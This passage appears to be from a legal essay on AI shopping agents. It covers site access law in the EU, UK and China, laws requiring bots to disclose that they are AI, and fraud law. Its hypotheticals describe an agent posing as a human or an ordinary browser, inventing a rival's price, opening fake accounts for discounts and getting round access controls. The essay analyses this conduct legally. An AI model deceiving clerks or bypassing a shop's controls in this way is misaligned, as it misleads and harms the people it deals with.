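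Oddly, an operator whose database does not qualify for protection may be able to impose more restrictions than one whose database does. Ryanair still has to show, under national law, that the other side accepted its terms. When an agent ticks the box for its user, it is unclear, as in American law, whether the user, the developer or nobody has agreed.

#### A German ruling on booking portals

Ryanair also sued a German portal that looked up its flights and booked them for customers for a fee. The portal had ticked the box accepting Ryanair's terms, and Ryanair argued that ignoring the ban in them was unfair competition. In April 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a company doesn't unfairly obstruct an airline merely by booking flights against the wishes stated in its terms. Ryanair wanted customers to visit its own site, where it could show them advertisements and sell them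 hotels and car hire, but the judges gave more weight to consumers' interest in comparing prices. They indicated that the answer could differ if the portal had overcome a technical barrier, but that a box to tick was not one.

This case is closer to a shopping agent than most of the scraping cases are, because the portal completed a purchase that a consumer wanted. It concerned unfair competition and left room for other claims. These judges would probably give little weight to a shop's complaint that agents' users see fewer advertisements.

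### The opt-out from text and data mining

The EU gives robots.txt more legal force than Judge Stein did in the Ziff Davis case, though only within copyright law. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, including for profit, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. In December 2025, the higher regional court in Hamburg held that a ban on automated programs, written in ordinary English in a photo agency's terms, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations.

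Mining means any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns or trends. Copying pages to train a model generally fits that definition. An agent that fetches 60 reviews to a developer's server and ranks the headphones they cover arguably fits it too. The definition fits less naturally when a user asks her local agent to open one returns policy. The copies her browser makes in the process fall under an older exception for temporary copies, which the Court of Justice applied to ordinary web browsing in 2014.

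An opt-out removes a defence to copyright infringement but doesn't ban visits. The developer can still rely on the temporary-copy exception if it keeps nothing, and copyright doesn't protect a price. The shop's opt-out would therefore affect the use of its reviews and product descriptions but would hardly affect the purchase.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, or to enable someone to gain it, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence carries up to two years in prison and does not require bypassing a security measure. In *Ellis v. DPP* (2001), the High Court upheld the conviction of a graduate who had used university computers that students had left logged in.

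Perplexity's successful argument in the Ninth Circuit would help less here. A developer whose servers instruct a customer's browser to open her order history causes a computer to do something, and intends at least to enable access. It therefore matters less whose computer contacts the shop than whether the access is authorised.

Under section 17, a visitor needs consent from someone "entitled to control access" of the kind in question. The shop plainly has that control, while the customer probably has only the shop's permission to use her account. With a remote agent, the developer itself enters the account and needs its own consent. A letter from the shop refusing consent would show that the developer had none and knew it. With a local agent, the customer can argue that the shop has already consented to her reading her orders, and that reading them through software is the same kind of access.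 A 1999 House of Lords decision about an American Express employee supports her, because it linked "kind" to acts such as reading or altering data. No reported case has tested the point on an AI agent. The Act creates no civil claim, so a shop would have to persuade prosecutors to act.

The Home Office has been reviewing the Computer Misuse Act since 2021, mainly because security researchers fear prosecution. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, which would not cover a shopping agent.

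UK regulators have said more about the businesses that run agents than about the sites those agents visit. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, predicted that agents would soon shop on people's behalf and stressed that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they build or deploy handle personal data. In March the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do. Neither regulator's statement covers whether a shop may refuse its customers' agents.

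### China's disputes over phone assistants

The most visible dispute over agents outside the United States began in December 2025, when ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the phone brand Nubia released a prototype phone called the M153. Its assistant, Doubao, read the screen and simulated taps to operate other companies' apps. Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, was surprised that Nubia's parent, ZTE, had given the assistant system-level permissions without the app developers' consent. Users soon reported that WeChat was closing unexpectedly. According to the OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* (2025), accounts were suspended, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's functions in financial and gaming apps. WeChat's representative said the company had taken no specific action and that existing security controls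 might have been responsible.

ByteDance tried a different approach when it released a consumer version in September 2026, with phone operation still in beta (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*). It published a protocol that let app developers allow or refuse automation for a whole app, a page or a particular action, and gave them 30 days to respond. The assistant would not operate apps that had explicitly refused, so in effect not responding counted as permission. By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, including WeChat, the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the rival AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounted for 65 of them.

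A rival phone maker, StepFun, took the opposite approach and used only the interfaces that apps chose to open. The business site Huxiu says in *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) that this won StepFun nearly a hundred partners but left them in control of which services to open. The delivery company Meituan opened its errand service but not its food delivery.

#### The Guangzhou injunction

On April 30, 2026, China's Guangzhou Internet Court granted an interim order against the supplier of another AI agent, an open-source program that used Android-style accessibility permissions, designed for disabled people, to tap and type in other apps. MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) reports that the order required the supplier to stop developing and operating the program immediately. *智能体第一案，判了什么*, a commentary on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), reports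 that the developer also had to withdraw the downloads and delete its tutorials and related data, and that the court rejected its defense that the software was open-source and non-profit.

The claim rested on unfair competition. A revision of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law that took effect in October 2025 forbids companies from bypassing another business's "technical management measures" to obtain data it lawfully holds, if this harms the business and disrupts competition. The same article has a catch-all ban on using technology to obstruct other companies' online services. A plaintiff does not have to show unauthorized access to a computer.

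TMTPost's commentator interpreted the Guangzhou order as requiring "dual authorisation", or consent from both the user and the platform, and likened it to Amazon's injunction against Perplexity, which has since been overturned. The order is only provisional, and the developer had allegedly bypassed safeguards, so it doesn't establish that a platform's refusal alone is enough to prohibit access.

#### When does an automated tap become unfair?

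In September, the Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026), published a model case that involves no AI but is even closer on consent. A company sold delivery riders a device, which the platform did not want them to use, that tapped their phone screens to grab orders faster than a human could. A Guangzhou district court awarded the platform's operators 3 million yuan, according to the newspaper Yicai (第一财经, *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例*, 2026). The device harmed other riders, who lost orders to its buyers, as well as restaurants and customers. Automation did similar damage in the American ticket cases. An agent that buys one of a thousand identical headphones harms no other shopper, so the reasoning applies poorly to ordinary purchases.

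Many Chinese academics reject dual authorisation. At a seminar in August, reported in 网易's *专家热议智能体治理边界* (2026), speakers compared an on-screen agent to a friend asked to look at the user's phone and press the buttons. One of them, Liang Weiliang, argued that none of China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws requires the platform's consent. Nearly all the speakers in the published account agreed with each other and favoured Doubao, so it is weak evidence of what courts will do. A September seminar at Fudan University was more balanced. The lawyer Chi Cheng argued there that evading a control isn't automatically illegal, but that a user's wish doesn't automatically justify it, as the journalist Ning Jiayan reported in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026). He would let agents book tickets but return decisions about assets to the user.

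The scholar Zhai Wei told the Fudan seminar that a dominant platform might also be breaking the law if it shuts out agents without good reason, either by abusing its position or by violating the unfair-competition law's ban on malicious incompatibility. Another speaker pointed out that dominance is difficult to prove in China.

### The user consents and the site forbids

The table shows the developer's likely legal position if the shop has asked it in writing to keep its agent out of customer accounts and a customer uses the agent there anyway. It assumes that the agent doesn't bypass a CAPTCHA or block.

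| | Local agent | Remote agent with the user's login |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Ninth Circuit) | Probably no CFAA liability, because the user accesses the site | Probably CFAA liability, because of the letter |
| EU | Probably no hacking offence under the directive's minimum rule | Uncertain, and riskier in states such as France |
| UK | Uncertain, because it depends on what the shop's consent to its customer covers | Probably an offence, though prosecution seems unlikely |
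| China | Risk of an unfair-competition claim, greater if the agent gets round safeguards | The same risk, and perhaps a greater one if the developer collects data |

Running the agent on the user's device helps a developer most in the United States. It did not protect the developer in Guangzhou, whose software also ran on the user's phone. Bypassing a technical barrier weakens the developer's legal position in the United States, Europe, the UK and China. Breaking the terms of use is rarely a crime in any of them.

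The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to give rival AI tools the same access as their own, according to one speaker at Fudan. The Act's interoperability duty covers designated operating systems and virtual assistants, so it might help an agent running on a phone, but it doesn't require an online shop to admit one.

Bank accounts are an exception in both the EU and the UK. Under payment rules that the EU adopted in 2015 and the UK has kept, a bank must let a payment firm licensed by a regulator start a payment from a customer's account if the customer agrees, even if the firm has no contract with the bank. The bank can refuse only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. In return, the firm must identify itself to the bank for each payment, which is roughly what Perplexity declined to do at Amazon.

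## Must an agent tell people that it is an AI?

A signature or user-agent string identifies an agent to a server. Other laws determine whether anyone must tell a person, such as the clerk in the headphone shop's chat window, that the customer asking for a discount is software. In the United States these laws come mostly from the states, and most of them protect consumers who are talking to a business's bot, whereas in the headphone example a consumer's bot is talking to a business's clerk. The EU's AI Act covers both situations, and since August 2, 2026 it has required developers to build agents that tell people they are dealing with AI.

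### California's bot law

The best-known American rule is section 17941 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, which has applied since July 2019. A person breaks it by using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while intending both to mislead them about the bot's "artificial identity" and to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The deception must also be meant to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot avoids liability.

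Silence is therefore usually lawful. If the user asks her agent to get a discount, and it chats with the clerk without mentioning that it is software, she has not tried to hide anything and her request is genuine. If she instead tells the agent to pose as a human shopper and falsely claim that a rival sells the same headphones for $130, she probably meets both intent requirements. She wants the clerk to think the agent is human so that the clerk will believe the false price and make the sale. If the agent invents the price and claims to be human without being told to, it is hard to identify anyone who had either intent.

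Section 17941 covers communication with "another person", and the code's definition of a person includes companies, so both the clerk and the shop qualify. Most of the later state laws protect only consumers.

The definition of a bot is a bigger obstacle. Under Business and Professions Code section 17940, a bot is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An account that a customer has used herself for years and lends to an agent for one afternoon probably isn't a bot. An account that the agent opened and runs by itself fits the definition much better. A guest chat may not involve an account at all. The user could also argue that everything the agent does is the result of a person, namely her, which would echo the Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity's customers were the ones who accessed Amazon.

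The disclosure rule in section 17941 applies to bots on sites of any size, from a small shop's chat window to a large social network. Summaries of the law often say it applies only to sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, but that figure comes from the definition of an "online platform", a term that section 17941 never uses. The term matters in *Section 17942* (2018), which clarifies that the law puts no duty on service providers of such platforms, including web hosts and internet providers.

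These sections set no penalty of their own. Prosecutors would probably use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A shop that lost money could try to sue under the same law, but its loss would be only a $20 discount.

AB 410 would have removed most of these difficulties by requiring bots to disclose that they are bots at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). It lapsed when the 2025–2026 session ended.

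### State laws on business chatbots

#### California's AB 1609

California did pass a narrower rule, AB 1609. The governor signed it on September 28, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly nationwide revenue. These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must clearly disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The rule does not require proof of intent to deceive.

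An earlier draft of AB 1609 would have covered anyone who operated a customer service chatbot available to people in California (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). The current version has a revenue threshold that exempts most shops.

The act protects people whose account address is in California, and only public prosecutors can enforce it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The act has no rule on whether each conversation counts as a separate violation. If each one does, the owner of a chatbot that misled 1,000 customers could owe almost $10 million.

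AB 1609 also requires large businesses to let customers ask for a human. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. A customer could presumably have her AI agent make the request. The business would then have to find a person to talk to the agent, and the act doesn't require the agent to disclose that it is an AI.

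#### Maine

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* is shorter and broader. It bars anyone from using a chatbot or similar technology in trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe they are dealing with a human, unless there is clear and conspicuous notice that they are not. The law has no revenue threshold and does not require intent. According to *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, by the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint, it took effect in September 2025, covers voice as well as text, carries penalties of up to $1,000, and is enforced by the state attorney general.

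The law binds any "person", which could include a private individual, but it protects only a "consumer". The headphone shop isn't a consumer, and neither is its clerk, who is at work. The law could apply if the user had her agent sell her old headphones to someone in Maine, because the buyer would be a consumer. She might then have to make sure the buyer knew he was bargaining with software.

#### Utah

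The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier that uses generative AI to interact with an individual in connection with a consumer transaction to disclose it if the individual asks. The request must be "clear and unambiguous", so a comment such as "wow, you type fast" probably doesn't trigger the duty. People in licensed occupations must disclose without being asked when generative AI handles a sensitive interaction for them, such as giving medical or financial advice.

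A business can avoid the risk of missing a user's question about whether they are talking to an AI by having the AI say that it is one at the start of the conversation and throughout. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. The chapter also bars a business from defending itself under the state's consumer protection laws by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

The duty falls on suppliers, so a customer buying headphones does not have it, but it is less clear whether her agent's developer does. Utah's consumer sales law counts brokers as suppliers, and a developer that takes a commission on each purchase looks somewhat like a broker. The clerk is also an "individual" in a conversation about a consumer purchase, so if he asks directly whether he is talking to a person, the developer arguably has to make sure that the agent answers honestly. That reading stretches a statute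 meant for shops and professionals, and I would not expect Utah's regulator to start with such a case.

#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have made businesses tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. On May 14, 2026 the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. These are typically decisions about matters like jobs and loans, not the sale of a pair of headphones, so the act probably doesn't require either side in the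 shop's chat to disclose anything.

### When the agent makes a phone call

An agent could instead phone the shop using a synthetic voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act generally forbids artificial-voice calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, and places some restrictions on such calls to home lines. The recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

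These rules mostly don't cover a shop's ordinary landline. A sole trader who answers customers on a mobile phone has more protection, but someone who publishes a number for customers has probably consented to a call about stock or prices. FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by naming whoever is responsible for the call, but this doesn't reveal that the voice is AI.

The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that district courts may interpret the act for themselves rather than accept the FCC's interpretation. A court could therefore decide that the act does not cover AI voices, although a synthetic voice fits the word "artificial" quite naturally.

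California has a stricter rule for machines that dial numbers and play recorded messages. A natural, unrecorded voice must first explain the nature of the call, name the business and ask whether the person agrees to hear the recording, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis *AB 410*. Since 2025 the caller must also say so if the recording uses an artificial voice. An agent calling alone could not comply, since no human is there to speak first. But the rule may not apply to an agent that holds a conversation, because it isn't obviously playing a recorded message.

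### Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty applies whether the person is a consumer or someone at work, and whether or not anyone intends to deceive them. A shop that builds its own chatbot is a provider, and so is the developer of a shopping agent.

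Article 50(1) doesn't bind the user. If she tells her agent to pretend to be human, she hasn't broken it, but the agent's developer may have if the agent does so.

A developer outside the EU must comply with the act if it offers its agent on the EU market. Even if it doesn't, the act can still apply when people in the EU receive the agent's output, though not merely because of use that the developer could not have foreseen. A developer that sells only to Americans could therefore argue that the act does not apply if a customer sends the agent to a French shop. An open-source licence does not exempt an agent.

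#### What the Commission expects of agents

The European Commission published its interpretation, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, on July 20, 2026. Under the full text, in the Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), developers of agents that book, negotiate or buy must design them to disclose "their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting".

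A developer often can't know in advance whether its agent will meet a human. The Commission therefore says developers should build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet one, including a human who represents a company. In the headphone shop's chat window, for example, the agent may not know whether a clerk or a chatbot is typing, so it should disclose this by default. The agent should also make clear to its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

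An agent's duty to name its user has a weaker basis than its duty to disclose that it is an AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission derives the duty to name the user from the need for transparency about who delegated the task and who is accountable for the result.

That is stricter than the usual law for human agents, who can often buy for a client without revealing that the client exists. A company that wants to compare a rival's prices discreetly could send an employee to ask, but its AI agent would have to name the company. The Commission's reasoning has some force, because a human who hides a client becomes personally liable on the contract, while software cannot be liable. Still, a developer could reasonably argue that the duty to name the user needs a basis in the act itself.

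#### What counts as disclosure

The notice must be clear and distinguishable, and the person must get it no later than the first interaction. One sentence at the start of a chat or a label at the top of an email is usually enough. If a clerk takes over from a shop's chatbot partway through, the agent must notify the clerk too, because a notice that only the chatbot received doesn't inform him. The agent must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about this.

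The Commission rejects several methods of disclosure when a developer uses nothing else, including a sentence in the terms and conditions and metadata or a watermark that people can't see. A user-agent string or a signed request alone would therefore not satisfy the duty to the clerk. The Commission also considers the bare word "assistant" ambiguous. An agent that opened with "Hello, I'm Ms Weber's assistant" would fail even though it names its user, because a human assistant could write the same sentence.

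A developer needn't disclose that an agent is an AI if this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission accepts this exception for a coding chatbot that only professional programmers can use, but wants it limited to cases where there is almost no doubt that the person knows they are dealing with an AI. A clerk's general knowledge that some customers use agents would not be enough.

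#### Exchanges between machines

The Commission excludes backend calls between AI systems, including agents, from the rule if their outputs are not meant to reach a person. An agent that fills in the shop's checkout form is in much the same position, because a server processes the order and no human talks with the agent. Two agents negotiating the price of 100 headphones also fall outside the rule if no human takes part.

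The exclusion is harder to apply if the shop's chatbot forwards each offer to a manager for approval. The Commission wants the rule to apply when one agent works through another that deals directly with a person. But the manager isn't exchanging messages with the customer's agent, and the Commission excludes people who see AI output only through an intermediary. The guidelines don't settle which principle applies. A developer could avoid the problem by having the agent attach a plain-language notice to every offer.

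The rule also does not apply when a human does the communicating herself. If the agent drafts a message and the user reads it properly and sends it, the clerk is dealing with her, and nobody has to mention AI. The Commission does not accept that the mere possibility of human review is enough. If the agent sends 50 messages that a setting would have allowed the user to stop, she is not the clerk's main correspondent.

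#### Legal force and fines

The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. On July 20 the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they apply only from formal adoption, once all the language versions are ready. By November 5 the Commission's page offered 23 language versions and described the guidelines as adopted. The date of formal adoption matters little to developers, because Article 50(1) has applied since August 2. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the Commission intends the guidelines to shape how national authorities enforce the rule.

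Those national authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the AI Office a smaller role, which includes enforcement for systems whose supplier also makes the underlying model. That should cover agents that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic build on their own models. Anyone, including the clerk, can complain if they think a developer has broken the rule.

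Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

### The laws at the headphone shop

The table shows whether each law requires disclosure of the AI. The first three situations involve the customer's agent, and the last involves the shop's own chatbot and a human customer.

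| Law | Agent fills in the checkout page | Agent chats with the shop's chatbot | Agent chats with the human clerk | Shop's chatbot chats with a human customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California § 17941 | No, for an honest order | No, without intent to deceive | Only if someone hides the AI to deceive the clerk and get a deal | Only if the shop hides the AI to deceive the customer and make a sale |
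| California AB 1609 (from 2027) | No | No | No | Yes, if the shop's revenue exceeds $500 million and customers are likely to be misled |
| Maine | No | No | No, because the clerk is not a consumer | Yes, if a reasonable consumer could be misled |
| Utah | No | No | Probably not, though a developer that acts as a broker might have to if the clerk asks | Yes, if the customer clearly asks |
| Colorado (from 2027) | No | No | No | Probably not |
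| EU Article 50(1) | No, if nobody is meant to read what the agent enters | No, unless a person is reasonably likely to join | Yes, including the user's identity in the Commission's view | Yes, unless it is obvious |

In Maine, a customer's AI agent can bargain with a shop clerk without disclosing that it is AI, but the shop's chatbot must disclose this to the customer. In the EU, both must disclose it.

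### Does the clerk need to know?

State legislators had reasons to protect only the consumer. A business runs its chatbot at a scale no shopper can match, and a consumer may rely on the chatbot's advice about what to buy. The Commission is also concerned about misplaced trust, and it says Article 50(1) should help people judge how far to rely on an AI's output. A clerk relies much less on what a customer says, because if the payment goes through, the shop has sold its headphones at a price the clerk accepted.

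But the clerk may have accepted that price because he thought he was doing a person a favour. An agent can ask 40 shops for the same favour in a few minutes and keep bargaining indefinitely. If many customers used such agents, a shop that didn't know would set its discounts and staff its chat as if people were doing the bargaining.

Disclosure can also harm the user, since a shop that learns it is dealing with an agent may end the chat or close her account. Developers therefore have the same reason not to tell the clerk that Perplexity had to avoid a distinctive user-agent string at Amazon. Article 50(1) does not protect a user if the shop turns her agent away, whatever the shop's reason.

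On balance, the EU is right to put the duty to disclose on the developer. The user often won't know whether her agent is talking to a person or a chatbot, and she can't check every message it sends. The developer can write the notice once, and it adds only one sentence to the start of each chat.

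## Which deceptions by an agent are unlawful?

An agent that discloses it is AI, as the EU's AI Act now requires, can still lie about everything else. The law on lying in trade is much older than the disclosure laws, and it depends largely on what the lie was about and whom it misled. Fraud also requires a person who knew of the lie or was reckless about it, which is hard to apply when software makes up the lie by itself.

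An agent shopping for headphones could deceive the shop in five ways:

- posing as an ordinary browser, by sending Chrome's user-agent string so that the shop doesn't block it;
- posing as a human, for instance by answering "yes" when the clerk asks whether he is chatting with a person;
- opening fake accounts, say three under invented names, to claim a $20 new-customer discount three times;
- stating a false fact in a bargain, such as that a rival sells the same headphones for $130;
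- keeping silent about something material, such as the shop's having listed a $170 pair at $17 by mistake.

### What counts as fraud

A shop that sues for fraud in an American court has to prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement of fact;
- the fact was material, meaning that it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to deal;
- the defendant knew that the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, which lawyers call scienter;
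- the defendant meant the shop to rely on the statement, and the shop justifiably did;
- the shop suffered a loss as a result.

If the user typed "tell them a rival has it for $130" and the clerk then cut the price from $170 to $150, the shop can probably prove all five, though its loss is only $20. American courts are usually reluctant to let a liar blame the victim for believing a lie unless it was obviously false, so it probably wouldn't help the user that the clerk could have checked the rival's website in a minute. Courts would have less sympathy for a large retailer that tracks its competitors' prices all day.

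The three fake accounts fit the definition of fraud about as well, because each invented name is a false claim to be a new customer and costs the shop $20.

Posing as a human is harder to treat as fraud, because if the agent pays the full $170, the shop makes its usual profit and loses nothing. It is also unclear whether a user-agent string states a fact at all. Nearly every browser's string begins with "Mozilla", the code name of a 1990s browser, because websites once sent better pages to software that used the name. A judge may find it hard to treat one more inaccurate string as a serious statement of fact, although the shop can answer that it programmed its server to act on these strings and that the developer knew it.

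Silence is usually lawful between strangers. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant, Hector Organ, bought a large quantity of tobacco after learning, before the news was public, that Britain and the United States had made peace. The price soon jumped. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the Supreme Court held that he had no duty to disclose the news. American courts have since recognised exceptions. A person who has told half the truth must usually tell the rest, and a person who learns before the deal closes that their earlier statement was wrong must usually correct it. A buyer who knows that a $17 price is a mistake is also at more legal risk than Organ was, because Organ's seller knew what price he was asking.

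### Undoing a deal over an innocent falsehood

Contract law is more favorable to the shop. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential 1981 summary of American case law, a party can cancel a deal (lawyers call this rescission) if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation by the other side led it to agree. A material misrepresentation is enough even if the person who made it believed it was true. If the shop cancels, it takes back the headphones and refunds the price, but it normally gets no damages.

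If the user asked only for a good price and the agent invented the rival's offer, a fraud claim fails because no person knew the offer was false. But the rules on who is bound by an electronic deal treat the agent's messages as the user's own. She has therefore innocently told the clerk something false and material, and the shop can probably rescind the sale. Rescinding would not be worthwhile for one pair, since the shop would pay for postage and get back used headphones. If a company's agent bought 1,000 pairs, the discount would total $20,000, and the shop would have a good reason to rescind if it discovered the lie in time.

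A court might instead attribute the lie to the developer, whose model composed it. The Restatement lets a party cancel a contract over a third person's lie, unless the other party has already paid in good faith with no reason to know of the lie. The user has paid, so she would keep her discount. The shop is better off if the court treats the agent as her tool, an approach that helped Perplexity against Amazon.

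Posing as a human could also make a contract voidable, though this argument is newer. American agency law lets a seller cancel a sale if the buyer's agent falsely denied acting for anyone else, and the agent or the hidden buyer had notice that the seller would have refused to deal with that buyer. A shop that refuses AI agents could ask a court to extend this rule to an agent that denied being an AI. The shop would have to show that it would have refused the sale. That would be easier for Amazon, which can point to its letters to Perplexity, than for a shop that has never mentioned agents.

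English law also allows rescission for innocent falsehoods. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the shop can claim damages too, unless the other side proves it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. A user who didn't know that her agent had mentioned a rival could hardly prove that. German law requires deceit before a party can cancel on this ground, but its courts count an unsupported claim made "into the blue" as deceit. That could apply to a company that lets its agents quote prices nobody has checked.

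### Proving what a person knew

Carelessness alone isn't fraud. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They honestly thought official consent was a formality, but the authorities refused it. The House of Lords held that an honest belief, even an unreasonable one, defeats a claim of fraud. By the same reasoning, a shopper who honestly but carelessly trusts her agent to tell the truth does not commit fraud if it makes a false statement.

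When an employee lies to a customer, the employer can be liable for fraud without having known about the lie, because the employee had the guilty mind that fraud requires. Software has no guilty mind, so a shop deceived by an AI agent has to find a person who had one. Looking to the programmer, as the Singapore judges did in the cryptocurrency case, rarely helps with a general-purpose agent.

A user's instructions are the first evidence of whether she knew her agent would lie to a shop. Telling it to "say a rival has it for $130" proves that she knew, unless she believed the offer was real. "Get me a discount, whatever it takes" is much weaker evidence, since most people who write that aren't thinking of lying. If she reads the chat before paying, sees that the agent invented an offer and lets the order go ahead, the shop can argue that she had a duty to correct the lie and chose not to.

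A claim against a business is more likely to succeed if it alleges recklessness. Suppose a company's agents hold 500 chats a month with suppliers, and its own review finds invented rival offers in 50 of them. No employee knows that the agent is lying in any one chat, but the managers know that about one chat in ten contains a lie and that the suppliers can't tell which. American tort law treats a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker knows that he lacks the confidence or the basis that he implies. Managers who left the agents running after reading the review would have trouble defending themselves against a fraud claim, though before the review they were at most careless.

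Another difficulty arises in large companies, where an engineer may know that the model invents prices and a purchasing manager may know that it is bargaining with suppliers, but neither knows both. American courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can combine what several employees knew. Many require at least one person to have had the whole guilty state of mind.

### Why a bluff about price is different

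If the agent tells the clerk "I can't go above $150" when the user would pay $170, it is lying, but courts rarely give a remedy. Buyers and sellers expect each other to conceal their limits, so a clerk who believes such a statement isn't relying on it reasonably. Even the American Bar Association's model ethics rules for lawyers ordinarily don't treat a claim about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact.

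Courts have made the same distinction in criminal cases. In *United States v. Weimert* (2016), the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the fraud convictions of a bank executive who had misled both sides about their negotiating positions while selling the bank's stake in a property development. The judges thought making such deception a federal crime would turn much ordinary bargaining into fraud.

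Inventing a rival offer can be unlawful because whether the offer exists is a matter of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a Massachusetts landlord falsely told a tenant that someone else had offered a much higher rent, and the tenant agreed to pay more. The court let the tenant sue, although the state had long given sellers wide freedom to exaggerate. A clerk is in the same position when an agent falsely tells him that a rival charges $130, since he can't discount that claim as he would "I can't go above $150". The law tolerates vaguer talk, such as "I'm sure I can find these cheaper".

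This distinction may be harder to apply to AI agents. A person who says that $150 is her limit is describing her own mind, which can change, whereas an agent that says "my user has set a limit of $150" is describing an instruction that either exists or doesn't, and a shop could check it against a signed spending mandate. If shops come to trust such statements, a court might treat a false one as a lie about a fact. Developers could avoid the problem by having their agents decline to discuss the limit.

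### Wire fraud and a buyer who pays in full

Wire fraud is a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers schemes that use interstate communications, such as the internet, to obtain money or property through materially false statements, with intent to defraud. Unlike a shop that sues for fraud, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie or that the scheme succeeded. They do have to prove that a person intended to defraud, so a lie the agent invented unprompted is not wire fraud by its user.

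The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that federal fraud does not require the victim to suffer a net economic loss. Stamatios Kousisis helped manage a painting company that won two state contracts in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy its supplies from a qualifying disadvantaged business. The state suffered no net economic loss, and Kousisis argued that there could be no fraud without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the victim's injury in such cases as having spent money in reliance on lies, even if the victim nominally got its money's worth. As SCOTUSblog explains, the justices found that fraud at common law did not always require economic loss, and that they had twice rejected Kousisis's argument before.

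That could apply to an agent that denies being AI, pays the full $170 and collects the headphones from a shop that refuses to sell to agents. The shop has lost no money, but a prosecutor could argue that a lie made it part with its property. Prosecutors have brought a similar case against ticket brokers. The men behind Wiseguy Tickets paid sellers for their tickets, but used software to pass as ordinary fans and buy in bulk. In 2010 they pleaded guilty to federal charges, two of them to a conspiracy that included wire fraud.

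The main protection for an honest shopper is materiality, which the Court called a "demanding" requirement, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope* (2025). The ticket sellers had published purchase limits and built defences to enforce them, whereas most shops will sell headphones to anyone with a valid card. But the justices didn't settle which test of materiality applies. Justice Gorsuch, writing separately, feared that the statute could be used to prosecute victimless crimes, according to The Federal Docket's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). An agent's white lie to a shop that received its full price looks like the kind of case he had in mind.

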